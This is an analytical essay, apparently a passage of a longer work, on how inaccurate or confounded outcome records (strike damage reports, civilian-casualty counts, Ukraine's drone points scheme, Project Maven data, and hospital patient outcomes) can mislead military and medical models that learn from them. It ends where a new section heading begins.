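The attackers have not yet been able to inspect Iran's missile bases on the ground, so Iranian losses can only be estimated, and the estimates differ widely. After the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel said that it had destroyed 50–60% of Iran's 200 to 250 launchers, or between 100 and 150. The Insider's *Penetrating blows* put the number of visually confirmed losses at 60 and cited another estimate of 20. Some of the strikes that Israel filmed hit decoys or obsolete launchers. But many real losses never appear on video, and Iran acknowledged the deaths of more than 50 launch crew members, which suggests that Israel hit dozens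 of working launchers.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Dawn's *Israel army claims dismantled around 300 Iranian missile launchers since Saturday* (2026) reported the army's claim on 4 March. By about 8 March, The Jerusalem Post (2026) was reporting that Israel had destroyed 75% of the launchers, up from 65% two days before. On 11 March the figure fell, although the bombing had continued. Vilches Arguello (2026), in *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*, reported a new assessment that two-thirds were out of action, with only half of those destroyed and the rest too badly damaged to use.

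Most of the American figures come from anonymous officials who described classified assessments to reporters. *U.S. can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, Reuters, 2026) draws on five such sources, and *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, CNN) draws on three. *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* (The Jerusalem Post) relays what officials told The Wall Street Journal in November. On the other side, *CENTCOM Commander Dismisses Reports That Iran Retains Most Of Its Missile* (Altman, 2026) covers Admiral Cooper's denial before the Senate, and *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) sets out the objections of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that sees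 a strong case for further strikes.

| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Launchers | Missiles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Israeli military | One third destroyed, one third unusable, about 160 of 500 working | About 1,500 left | Vilches Arguello |
| 27 March | US intelligence | No figure | One third certainly destroyed; another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried | Stewart and colleagues |
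| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact, possibly including buried ones | No figure | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% working, leaving out buried ones | No figure | Britzky and colleagues |
| Mid-May | US intelligence | About 70% of mobile launchers kept | About 70% kept | New York Times, in the Oman Observer |
| 14 May | Admiral Cooper | Published numbers "not accurate"; no figure | The same | Altman |
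| 26 May | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | About half lost | One third to one half lost | FDD |
| Mid-November | US intelligence | No figure | 1,500 to 2,500 left | The Jerusalem Post |

Buried launchers could account for the whole difference between the two estimates from early April. Britzky and colleagues explain that Israel leaves out launchers that are underground and cut off, while the American total may include them. If both countries started from the same 500 launchers, the American estimate of half is 250 and the Israeli estimate of 20–25% is 100 to 125. The estimates could both be right if the remaining 125 to 150 launchers were buried but not destroyed.

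According to the New York Times article, many launchers were buried because the Pentagon often chose to seal the entrances of a base instead of trying to destroy everything inside. It did so because it was short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia.

Reports of strike damage can become outdated when sites are repaired. The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours* describes American intelligence reports that Iranian crews were getting bombed bunkers and silos working again within hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated* describes satellite images of a base near Kangavar, in western Iran, which showed two bombed tunnel entrances and a damaged road in March. Weeks later, the entrances were open and the road was paved. An analyst who recorded the base as out of action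 in March would have been correct at the time, like a technician who records a drive as fixed forty days before it fails. By May, American agencies judged that about 90% of Iran's underground missile facilities were at least partly working.

The American estimate of surviving launchers rose from half in April to 70% in May. If the April figure already included buried launchers, digging them out would not by itself explain the rise. The May figure covers only mobile launchers, so the two may not be comparable. Iran may also have repaired damaged launchers or built new ones, which The Times of Israel's *IDF* (2026) describes as relatively simple, or the April estimate may have been too low. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right. The Week reports that decoys made it hard for American analysts to tell how many real weapons the strikes had destroyed, but the published accounts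 don't give the number of decoys.

The missile counts are less reliable than the launcher counts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies reasonably objects that nobody has a clear pre-war baseline, that Israel tends to count only missiles able to reach Israel, and that the New York Times figure combines ballistic and cruise missiles. Estimates of the pre-war stock ran from 2,500 to about 6,000, so "70% left" could mean 1,750 missiles or 4,200. These objections apply less to the reports on launchers and reopened bases, which don't depend on how many missiles Iran had. Israel's own figures were also inconsistent. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* reports that ministers heard in early April that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left. On 5 April an Israeli air force official put the number able to reach Israel at just over 1,000.

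Some of the reported figures conflict. The Jerusalem Post notes that even 1,500 missiles would be more than half of the estimated pre-war stock, which implies a stock of under 3,000. Admiral Cooper testified that more than 1,500 ballistic missiles were shot down during the war. If bombing destroyed another third of the stock, fewer than 500 should have remained, but the November estimate is at least three times that. New production doesn't explain the difference, because Iran can reportedly build only about 50 ballistic missiles a month, or some 350 between the ceasefire in April and mid-November. Either some of these figures are wrong or they count different things. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) adds that the officials called the November assessment low-confidence.

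A cautious reading is that the strikes did great damage, that early claims about launcher losses included many temporary losses as well as permanent ones, and that the size of the missile stock is known only to within a factor of about two.

### Public claims and internal assessments

In the Iranian case, the widest gap is between what politicians said and what their own intelligence agencies told them. On 9 March President Trump said that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". Less than three weeks later, American intelligence agencies could confirm the destruction of only a third of them. Similarly, in June 2025 Trump declared Iran's nuclear programme "obliterated", but a leaked preliminary assessment, made with low confidence, found the most heavily fortified sites structurally intact.

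An inflated speech is poor evidence that the military's own data are inflated, and sometimes it suggests that they are accurate. On 31 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that Iran had just fired fewer missiles and drones than in any other 24 hours of the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth's claims about Iran war contradict reality, officials say* quotes officials who said that launches had been lower on 14, 15 and 22 March and that internal documents contradicted his claim. If they were right, someone in the government had an accurate count, and a system trained on that count would not have learned Hegseth's error.

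The number of launches is a doubtful measure of damage. Hegseth and the White House often cited a 90% fall in Iranian attacks, but one person familiar with the American assessments told the newspaper that Iran was saving its missiles. Kelly Grieco, a military analyst at the Stimson Center, found that a growing share of the missiles Iran did fire were getting through.

Cooper's denial is harder to assess because he had access to the classified data and gave no number. His written claim to have "destroyed or buried" much of the arsenal and a report that Iran still had 70% of it in May could both be true if Iran had dug out most of the buried part.

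Internal records can be badly wrong too. The Butt Report found errors in the air force's operational records, and investigators in Kosovo found no trace of many strikes that NATO had listed as confirmed. In the 1991 Gulf War, US Central Command relied largely on pilots' reports and estimated that bombing had eliminated nearly half of Iraq's elite armoured divisions. CIA analysts, working from satellite images, saw far less damage, and the ground war showed that many of the tanks still worked.

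Political pressure can cause exaggerations in public statements to enter internal records. Just Security reports that American officers in Vietnam undercounted Viet Cong militia to show progress, and that analysts later complained of pressure from Central Command to describe the war against Islamic State more favorably. For Iran, there is no public evidence that this happened to the classified estimates, which were less favorable than officials' speeches throughout.

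### Civilian deaths missing from the count

Assessments that overstate the number of tanks destroyed can also understate civilian deaths, and both errors make a strike look better than it was. By 2017 the American-led coalition against Islamic State had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested that rate for *The Uncounted*, which The New York Times Magazine published in November 2017. Over 18 months they visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, soon after Islamic State had lost control of the area. They interviewed survivors and witnesses, looked for bomb fragments and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes. To avoid picking only the worst incidents, they tried to find every strike in three areas in and around Mosul. They found 103 and gave the dates and coordinates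 to coalition analysts to check against their records. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate.

The factor of 31 may not hold for the whole campaign, because three areas around one city are not a random sample of Iraq, and strikes on towns probably kill more civilians than strikes on open country. But only an extraordinary difference between places could explain the whole gap. Even allowing for a large sampling error, the sample of about a hundred strikes implies a true rate of at least 13% in those areas, about twenty times the official figure.

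Coalition analysts judged most strikes from overhead imagery, which can't show who is inside a building. Just Security describes cases in Syria where reviewers relying on this imagery took the people killed for combatants, until local sources reported mass civilian casualties. Each such mistake removes a civilian death from the record and adds an enemy one. The coalition also recorded a strike as harming no civilians unless its own staff noticed a death or someone outside reported one, and families under Islamic State's rule had little chance of filing a complaint.

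Khan and Gopal found no Islamic State target nearby in about half of the strikes that killed civilians. One of these strikes hit two neighbouring houses in Mosul in September 2015, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted its video of the strike online and described it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory.

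## Do military AI systems learn from those reports?

There is no public evidence that false strike reports have made a targeting model worse. The exaggerated claims from Kosovo and Iran aren't evidence that anyone trained a model on them. Ukraine is the best place to look for such evidence, because its forces file hundreds of thousands of strike reports and give AI developers footage from the same battlefield software.

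### Points for confirmed hits

Under a Ukrainian scheme called "Army of Drones: Bonus", or e-points, military units earn points for the Russian soldiers and equipment they hit. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes how units upload videos of their strikes for analysts in Kyiv to check. The analysts sort successful strikes into "hit" and "destroyed". When the BBC visited, units earned 40 points for destroying a tank and 20 for damaging one. The reward for killing a soldier had risen from 2 points to 6 because Russia had begun to attack in small groups on foot or on motorbikes. Janes, a defence publisher, later put the figure for a casualty at 12.

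At first, units could convert their points into cash. They can now also spend them on Brave1 Market, a government website that sells drones, components and ground robots. A Censor.NET article, *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026), reports that units have used points to order more than 181,000 items in 2026, for 14 billion hryvnias, and that about 95% of drone units take part.

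A strike report therefore helps determine how many drones a unit has for its next strikes. This is a feedback loop even without AI, and a unit that overstates its successes gets equipment that a more careful unit doesn't. Commanders also learn from the reports. *Confirmed in the DELTA system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes how verified reports feed the analytics that the General Staff uses to make decisions.

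A soldier who identified himself as Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He also said they would deliberately attack vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. If one unit earns 20 points for damaging a tank, for example, another may hope to earn 40 by destroying it. Other soldiers the BBC asked liked the scheme, and there are no published figures on how often either practice occurs. Dymytro's account is therefore evidence that the temptation exists, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

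The second strike is sometimes useful, since the Russians could otherwise tow the damaged tank away and repair it. But the report then credits a drone with destroying a tank that could no longer move. Anyone who used such reports to compare drone types would overrate the type that units use to finish off disabled vehicles.

### What the videos can prove

Units reportedly have to support each claim with at least two videos. One is often not enough, because an attack drone's camera cuts out when the drone explodes, and only a second drone watching from a distance can show the result.

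With two videos, analysts can reject a strike that never took place or plainly missed. If they compare times and coordinates, they can also notice when two units submit the same explosion, but if two drones arrived within seconds of each other, it may be hard to tell whose caused it.

The videos are much weaker evidence of what happened before and after the strike. A tank may look intact from above even though another unit disabled it the day before, and a burning tank may be back in service a month later. An analyst could discover the earlier damage by looking up previous strikes at the same spot, but only if someone reported them. A second camera doesn't help against a good decoy, because it films the same object from the air.

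The scheme also affects which strikes get reported. It rewards hits and kills but not misses, so crews have little reason to upload a miss. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that a large percentage of drone missions fail because of jamming and other countermeasures. If jamming stopped four out of five drones of one type, but the fifth always destroyed its target, that type would have a perfect record in the uploaded videos. This is the selective labels problem again, and checking the videos more carefully would not solve it.

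### From the battlefield to the training set

Most of the footage that Ukraine offers to AI developers comes from DELTA, the software in which its forces share a digital map of the battlefield. According to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, troops logged over 200,000 drone strikes in DELTA in June 2026. The system also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and in a year it collected 820,000 reports on the results of engagements. So DELTA contains both outcome reports and footage that developers could use for training.

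On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had run the points scheme as digital minister, announced that Ukrainian companies and allied countries could train AI models on this material but not take the videos away. The platform for this is Avengers Labs. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that it holds 5 million annotated frames.

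Britain became the first foreign partner in August. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting. This may also prevent a company that doubts a label from tracing it back to the crew who saw the target.

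In June 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies* reported that more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using a separate service, Brave1 Dataroom, to work with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets. One of the main purposes is to build drones that intercept Russia's Shahed attack drones.

### What the labels record

A label on a battlefield video could record what an object is, such as "tank", or whether the strike worked, such as "destroyed". Everything Ukraine has published about these datasets points to the first kind. The ministry lists the contents of Avengers Labs as tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, writes that developers use the data to train models to recognise and classify objects. The ministry's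 own measure of success is also about recognition: a system trained on the dataset finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. (That figure leaves open how often the system marks something that isn't a target.)

There are a few hints of the second kind. The ministry's *Smart weapons* lists "assessment of engagement effectiveness" among the jobs that AI does, which suggests that software may help judge whether strikes succeeded. Steckler and Winter-Levy say the footage shows strikes and the targets' attempts to evade them. A developer with access to DELTA could match the videos to the strike reports and train a model to predict which attacks succeed. Someone has probably thought of this, but there is no public account of anyone doing it.

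The distinction matters because a wrong strike report has different effects on the two kinds of label, as in these four invented cases:

| What happened | Is the label "tank" true? | Is the report "destroyed by this strike" true? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone burns out a working tank | Yes | Yes |
| A drone damages a tank, which a crew later repairs | Yes | No |
| A drone hits a tank that another unit had already wrecked | Yes | No |
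| A drone bursts an inflatable tank | No | No |

A model that learns from outcomes would learn something false from three of these cases, while a model that learns to recognise tanks would do so only from the last. In that case, the error comes from the person who labelled the image, but the strike report could still make the problem worse if that person treats "tank destroyed" as proof that the object was a tank.

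Ukraine's rules create another such link. Under the ministry's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*, a reconnaissance crew can earn points for spotting a target far behind the front, and more if someone confirms that the target was hit. If the target is a convincing decoy, the crew may still earn the extra points, and the confirmed hit may look like independent evidence that the crew identified the target correctly.

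Points may also influence which objects appear in the training data. When the points awarded for a soldier triple relative to those for a tank, crews have reason to film more infantry, and the footage used to train a model will show more infantry whether or not the Russian army has changed. This shifts the mix of examples without making any label false.

Wrecks are a harder case for a recognition model. A burnt-out tank is still a tank, so the label is correct, but a drone that flies into it is wasted. The photograph in the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* data shows four destroyed vehicles in a snowy field, each with a green targeting marker. It is a publicity picture and may not show the real system at work, but it illustrates why a developer might want to know a target's condition. Strike reports are an obvious place to look.

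Poorly chosen training data can also make a targeting model inaccurate, even without false strike reports. According to Air Force Times, one American model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the choice of training data, a fault unrelated to strike results. Outdated inputs are a separate problem. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, reportedly involved outdated intelligence, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* did not blame AI.

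### Project Maven in Somalia

The American military has used AI to find targets for longer than Ukraine has, but publishes much less about its use. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and later grew to cover satellite images and other sources. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, tried to find out what happened after Maven's software arrived in Somalia in December 2017.

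In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) compared the strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The Intercept published the analysis on the same day, 18 November, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

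| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

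Maven may have contributed to both changes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But much else changed at around the same time. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike without the software, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from theirs.

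Strikes counted as "after Maven" did not necessarily use Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, though more than half of its detections were wrong. An unknown number of the 153 strikes therefore had no help from AI.

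The strike counts also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the organization collecting the data changed partway through the second period. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* says other countries also bomb Somalia, and their attacks can be attributed to the United States if American strikes are defined too broadly.

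Shabibi is careful about most of this. The Intercept's version acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, and its main conclusion is only that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm. That seems right, and the data offer just as little evidence that Maven increased harm.

The analysis also doesn't test whether Maven learned from its results. If Maven did, what it learned would have depended on which casualty record it used. The Intercept (2020) reported in February that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars' minimum count for the two years after Maven's arrival is 79. A model trained on the official record would have learned that strikes in Somalia almost never hurt civilians.

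### Strikes with no record of the AI's part

Comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't would be a better test than a before-and-after comparison. The American military's answers about one death in Iraq suggest that it may be unable to do this itself.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars and The Independent investigated the death together and published their findings on 10 March 2026, in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

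A Central Command spokesperson first told them that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI in the targeting, then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the command can't tell, the investigation may have found no indication of AI only because nobody recorded its use.

For Maven to learn from al-Rawi's death, engineers would need to know whether the software had marked the car, with what confidence, which version was running and whether an analyst had overruled it. If Maven marked the car as a threat, they could use the case to correct it. But if an analyst picked the car from other intelligence, training Maven on the case would adjust it for an error it didn't make. Without a record of these details, the engineers can't tell which happened, even if the report of the death is accurate.

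The same gap prevents anyone from judging the software over many strikes. If 20% of strikes harm civilians and half of all strikes use AI, the rate could be 10% with AI and 30% without it, the reverse, or 20% for both. The overall rate is the same in all three cases, but the military should use the software more in the first and stop using it in the second.

The problem may be paperwork more than technology. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, attaches a standard notice to intelligence products made by AI. Someone would have to copy that notice into the file on each strike, and then into any investigation of the result. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. Other offices may keep classified logs that the spokesperson could not see.

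Outcome reports are also likely to become scarcer. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Hegseth cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

### Can people and other sensors catch the errors?

False reports probably do less damage in practice than they could in theory, because people usually review a model's output before anyone fires, and analysts rarely rely on a single picture. The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, which urges the American army to copy DELTA, describes the process. The AI marks a probable object in a video stream, and a person classifies it only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car", "howitzer" or "unknown". Other units then add what they know to the same entry. A second crew may see the object from another angle, or an electronic warfare team may recognise its radio emissions.

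The last of these is the most valuable, because a radio receiver and a camera are unlikely to be fooled in the same way. An inflatable tank looks like a tank but sends no radio signals. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that people with direct combat experience annotate the Ukrainian footage, so the training data also benefit from human knowledge.

These checks are strongest before a strike, when the task is to identify an object. They help less in judging whether the strike worked, because by then the vehicle may be a burnt shell that no longer emits anything. They also depend on people having time. If an analyst took five minutes to verify each of the 6,600 drone strikes a day in June 2026, the job would need about 70 analysts working eight-hour shifts. In Manson's book, one American officer describes approving Maven's suggestions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Some drones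 that use models trained on Avengers data can enter an area, find a target and act without waiting for anyone to classify it.

An enemy can also deceive the other sensors. Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, now runs a company whose decoys imitate the electronic signatures of real units. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) argues that armies should aim their deceptions at the whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers, as well as at the enemy commander. He has seen a fake radio call draw Russian soldiers out of a bunker, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", even though his company would gain from a demonstration.

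Maurin also expects a decoy's advantage to be temporary. A new design may fool a classifier at first, but the classifier can learn to recognise it from confirmed examples. Confirmation is much easier for some targets than for others. According to media reports Maurin cites, about half the drones in Russia's mass attacks have been unarmed decoys that look like Shaheds on radar. Many of them come down in Ukraine, where people can examine the wreckage and correct the label. Analysts in Kyiv have only video when the target is a burnt howitzer behind Russian lines.

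## What do medical models learn from the outcomes in patient records?

Hospitals have better outcome data than air forces because they know which patients died and seldom face an enemy trying to mislead them. But doctors act on a model's prediction to change what happens, so a patient recorded as surviving may never have been in danger, or may have survived because doctors acted on the model's warning. Recorded diagnoses and costs also depend on whom doctors test and what insurers pay for.

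### A correct warning that looks like a false alarm

Suppose 100 patients a year come into a hospital with a certain pattern of low blood pressure and abnormal blood tests, and 40 of them die under ordinary care. A model trained on their records predicts a 40% risk of death for this pattern. It alerts a doctor whenever the risk is above 20%, so doctors now treat these patients early, and only 10 die. Engineers retrain the model on that year's records. The retrained model predicts a 10% risk, so the alerts stop. If doctors then return to ordinary care, 40 patients die the next year.

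As with the greased conveyor drive, nothing in the records is false. If the engineers retrain the model every year on only the latest year's records, the hospital will have 10 deaths one year and 40 the next, so this is a case where retraining never converges. If they train on all the years together, starting with one from before the model was in use, the alerts will still lapse every third year.

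Recording who received early treatment helps, but only up to a point. If doctors treat every patient the model flags, the new data contain no untreated patients with the flagged pattern. The only evidence of what happens without treatment is in the old records, which gradually go out of date.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019) that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model warns that a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure holds, so a standard evaluation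 counts the warning as a mistake.

### A poor prognosis that confirms itself

The error goes in the opposite direction when doctors use a prediction to decide who is beyond help. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients whose lungs have failed after a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime and could now save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

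A model that does this kind of harm can also appear to perform well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis, but their tumours respond best to radiation.

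At a hypothetical hospital, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours live six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% live that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, so a model trained on its records predicts six-month survival rates of 60% and 40%. If the hospital now gives radiotherapy only to patients with at least a 50% predicted chance of surviving six months, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it. They are the only ones who benefit from it, and 20 more in every 100 of them die within six months.

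The AUC, or area under the curve, is the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after the hospital adopts the model, because the new policy widened the gap between the two groups.

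Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in the AUC means for patients in a simple setting, where the model divides patients by one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
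| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom row, and a warning system that prompts a new treatment belongs in the top row. A rising AUC is a bad sign in both rows.

A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed rates, would show that something had changed, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But the standard response is to recalibrate the model to 20%, which makes the case for withholding treatment look even stronger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors are treating the same patients as before, or the treatment has no effect on the patients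 whose treatment changed.

These results come from proofs and numerical experiments, not patient data. In the experiments, some models did harm while their AUC rose, even when the treatment helped on average and worked about equally well for both groups. How often this happens in hospitals is unknown, but doctors do use this kind of policy in small-cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores serve partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

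### How much damage retraining does

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated repeated retraining on real intensive-care records to study how wrong predictions can become true. For example, a model mistakenly rates a patient as terminally ill, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. When the simulated clinicians trusted the model completely, its false positive rate (the share of would-be survivors it predicted would die) rose with each update.

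In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same team looked more closely at the mechanism. They used about 31,000 records to build a model that predicted death within 48 hours, updated it every year, and recorded a death whenever the model had falsely predicted one. Such a model can look stable or even improved when engineers test it on the recorded outcomes, while it gets worse at predicting who would have died anyway. Complex neural networks deteriorated more than simple ones when the initial error rate was high, because they fitted the corrupted labels more closely. The alert threshold that maximised a standard accuracy score at launch had a false positive rate of 19%, but a stricter threshold with a rate of 9% gave a better model in the long run.

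Hospitals often test a model in a "silent trial", in which doctors don't see its predictions. Adam and colleagues point out that such a trial can't reveal this problem, because hidden predictions don't change outcomes. Their own simulation assumes that a mistaken prognosis is always fatal, so it represents a worst case, not an estimate of what happens on a ward.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier work for assuming unrealistic neglect and obedience. They studied what happens when correct warnings save people, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. In one simulation, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a mortality model on one period and applied it to the next as if it were in use. At the lowest setting, they assumed that 5% of its correct warnings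 averted a death, and changed those patients' labels from death to survival. They then retrained the model and repeated the process.

The researchers set each version of the model to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%, and its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports the published result as a loss of 9% to 39% of the model's specificity after one retraining.

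The drop is surprisingly large for so few averted deaths, which may not be its only cause. The simulation also changed 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk from survivors to deaths, as if staff had paid them less attention. If about 10% of patients die, this adds nearly as many deaths as the warnings avert. The added deaths are among people who looked healthy, so a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must flag many more healthy-looking patients.

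One model's success can also make a later model worse, and the later model's developers may not know the first one exists. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues first deployed a model that predicted kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings worked, 185 of these 404 patients survived instead, and the new model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%.

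Vaid and colleagues tried removing the patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and separately tried adding a field that marked those patients. Neither remedy fully restored performance, and both require hospitals to record which predictions doctors acted on. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which patients the predictions affect.

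The study closest to real use concerns CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In the conference poster *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patient charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Alerts they agreed with were more likely to lead to action.

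The team then used these observations to simulate retraining. In the scenario closest to CHARTwatch's actual use, about 10% of correct alerts prevented the bad outcome. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. Removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome seemed to help. The alerts and the clinicians' reactions were observed, but the damage from retraining was simulated. The estimate of that damage also depends on judging from patients' charts what would have happened without the alert, which nobody can observe.

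The loss is much smaller than the eight points of AUC lost in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, even though twice the share of correct warnings succeeded. The two studies used different models, patients and assumptions, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. The loss may be smaller because many CHARTwatch alerts had little chance to change care, since clinicians already knew about the patient or disagreed with the warning.

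A model can also get worse if it is never retrained. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) replayed several years of records to test how often to retrain a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the 2024 figure was 0.838, and monthly retraining worked almost as well. Because this was a replay, the model could not have influenced the admissions it learned from.

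That model therefore lost about one point of AUC a year as it aged, roughly the loss that Colacci and colleagues estimate from each retraining. The comparison is rough, since it sets a children's emergency department against a general ward, but it suggests that neither "always retrain" nor "never retrain" is a safe rule. None of these studies retrained a model in clinical use and then measured what happened to its patients. Opportunities to do so may be rare, since few approved AI medical devices are reported to have been retrained after release.

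### When a worse score is good news

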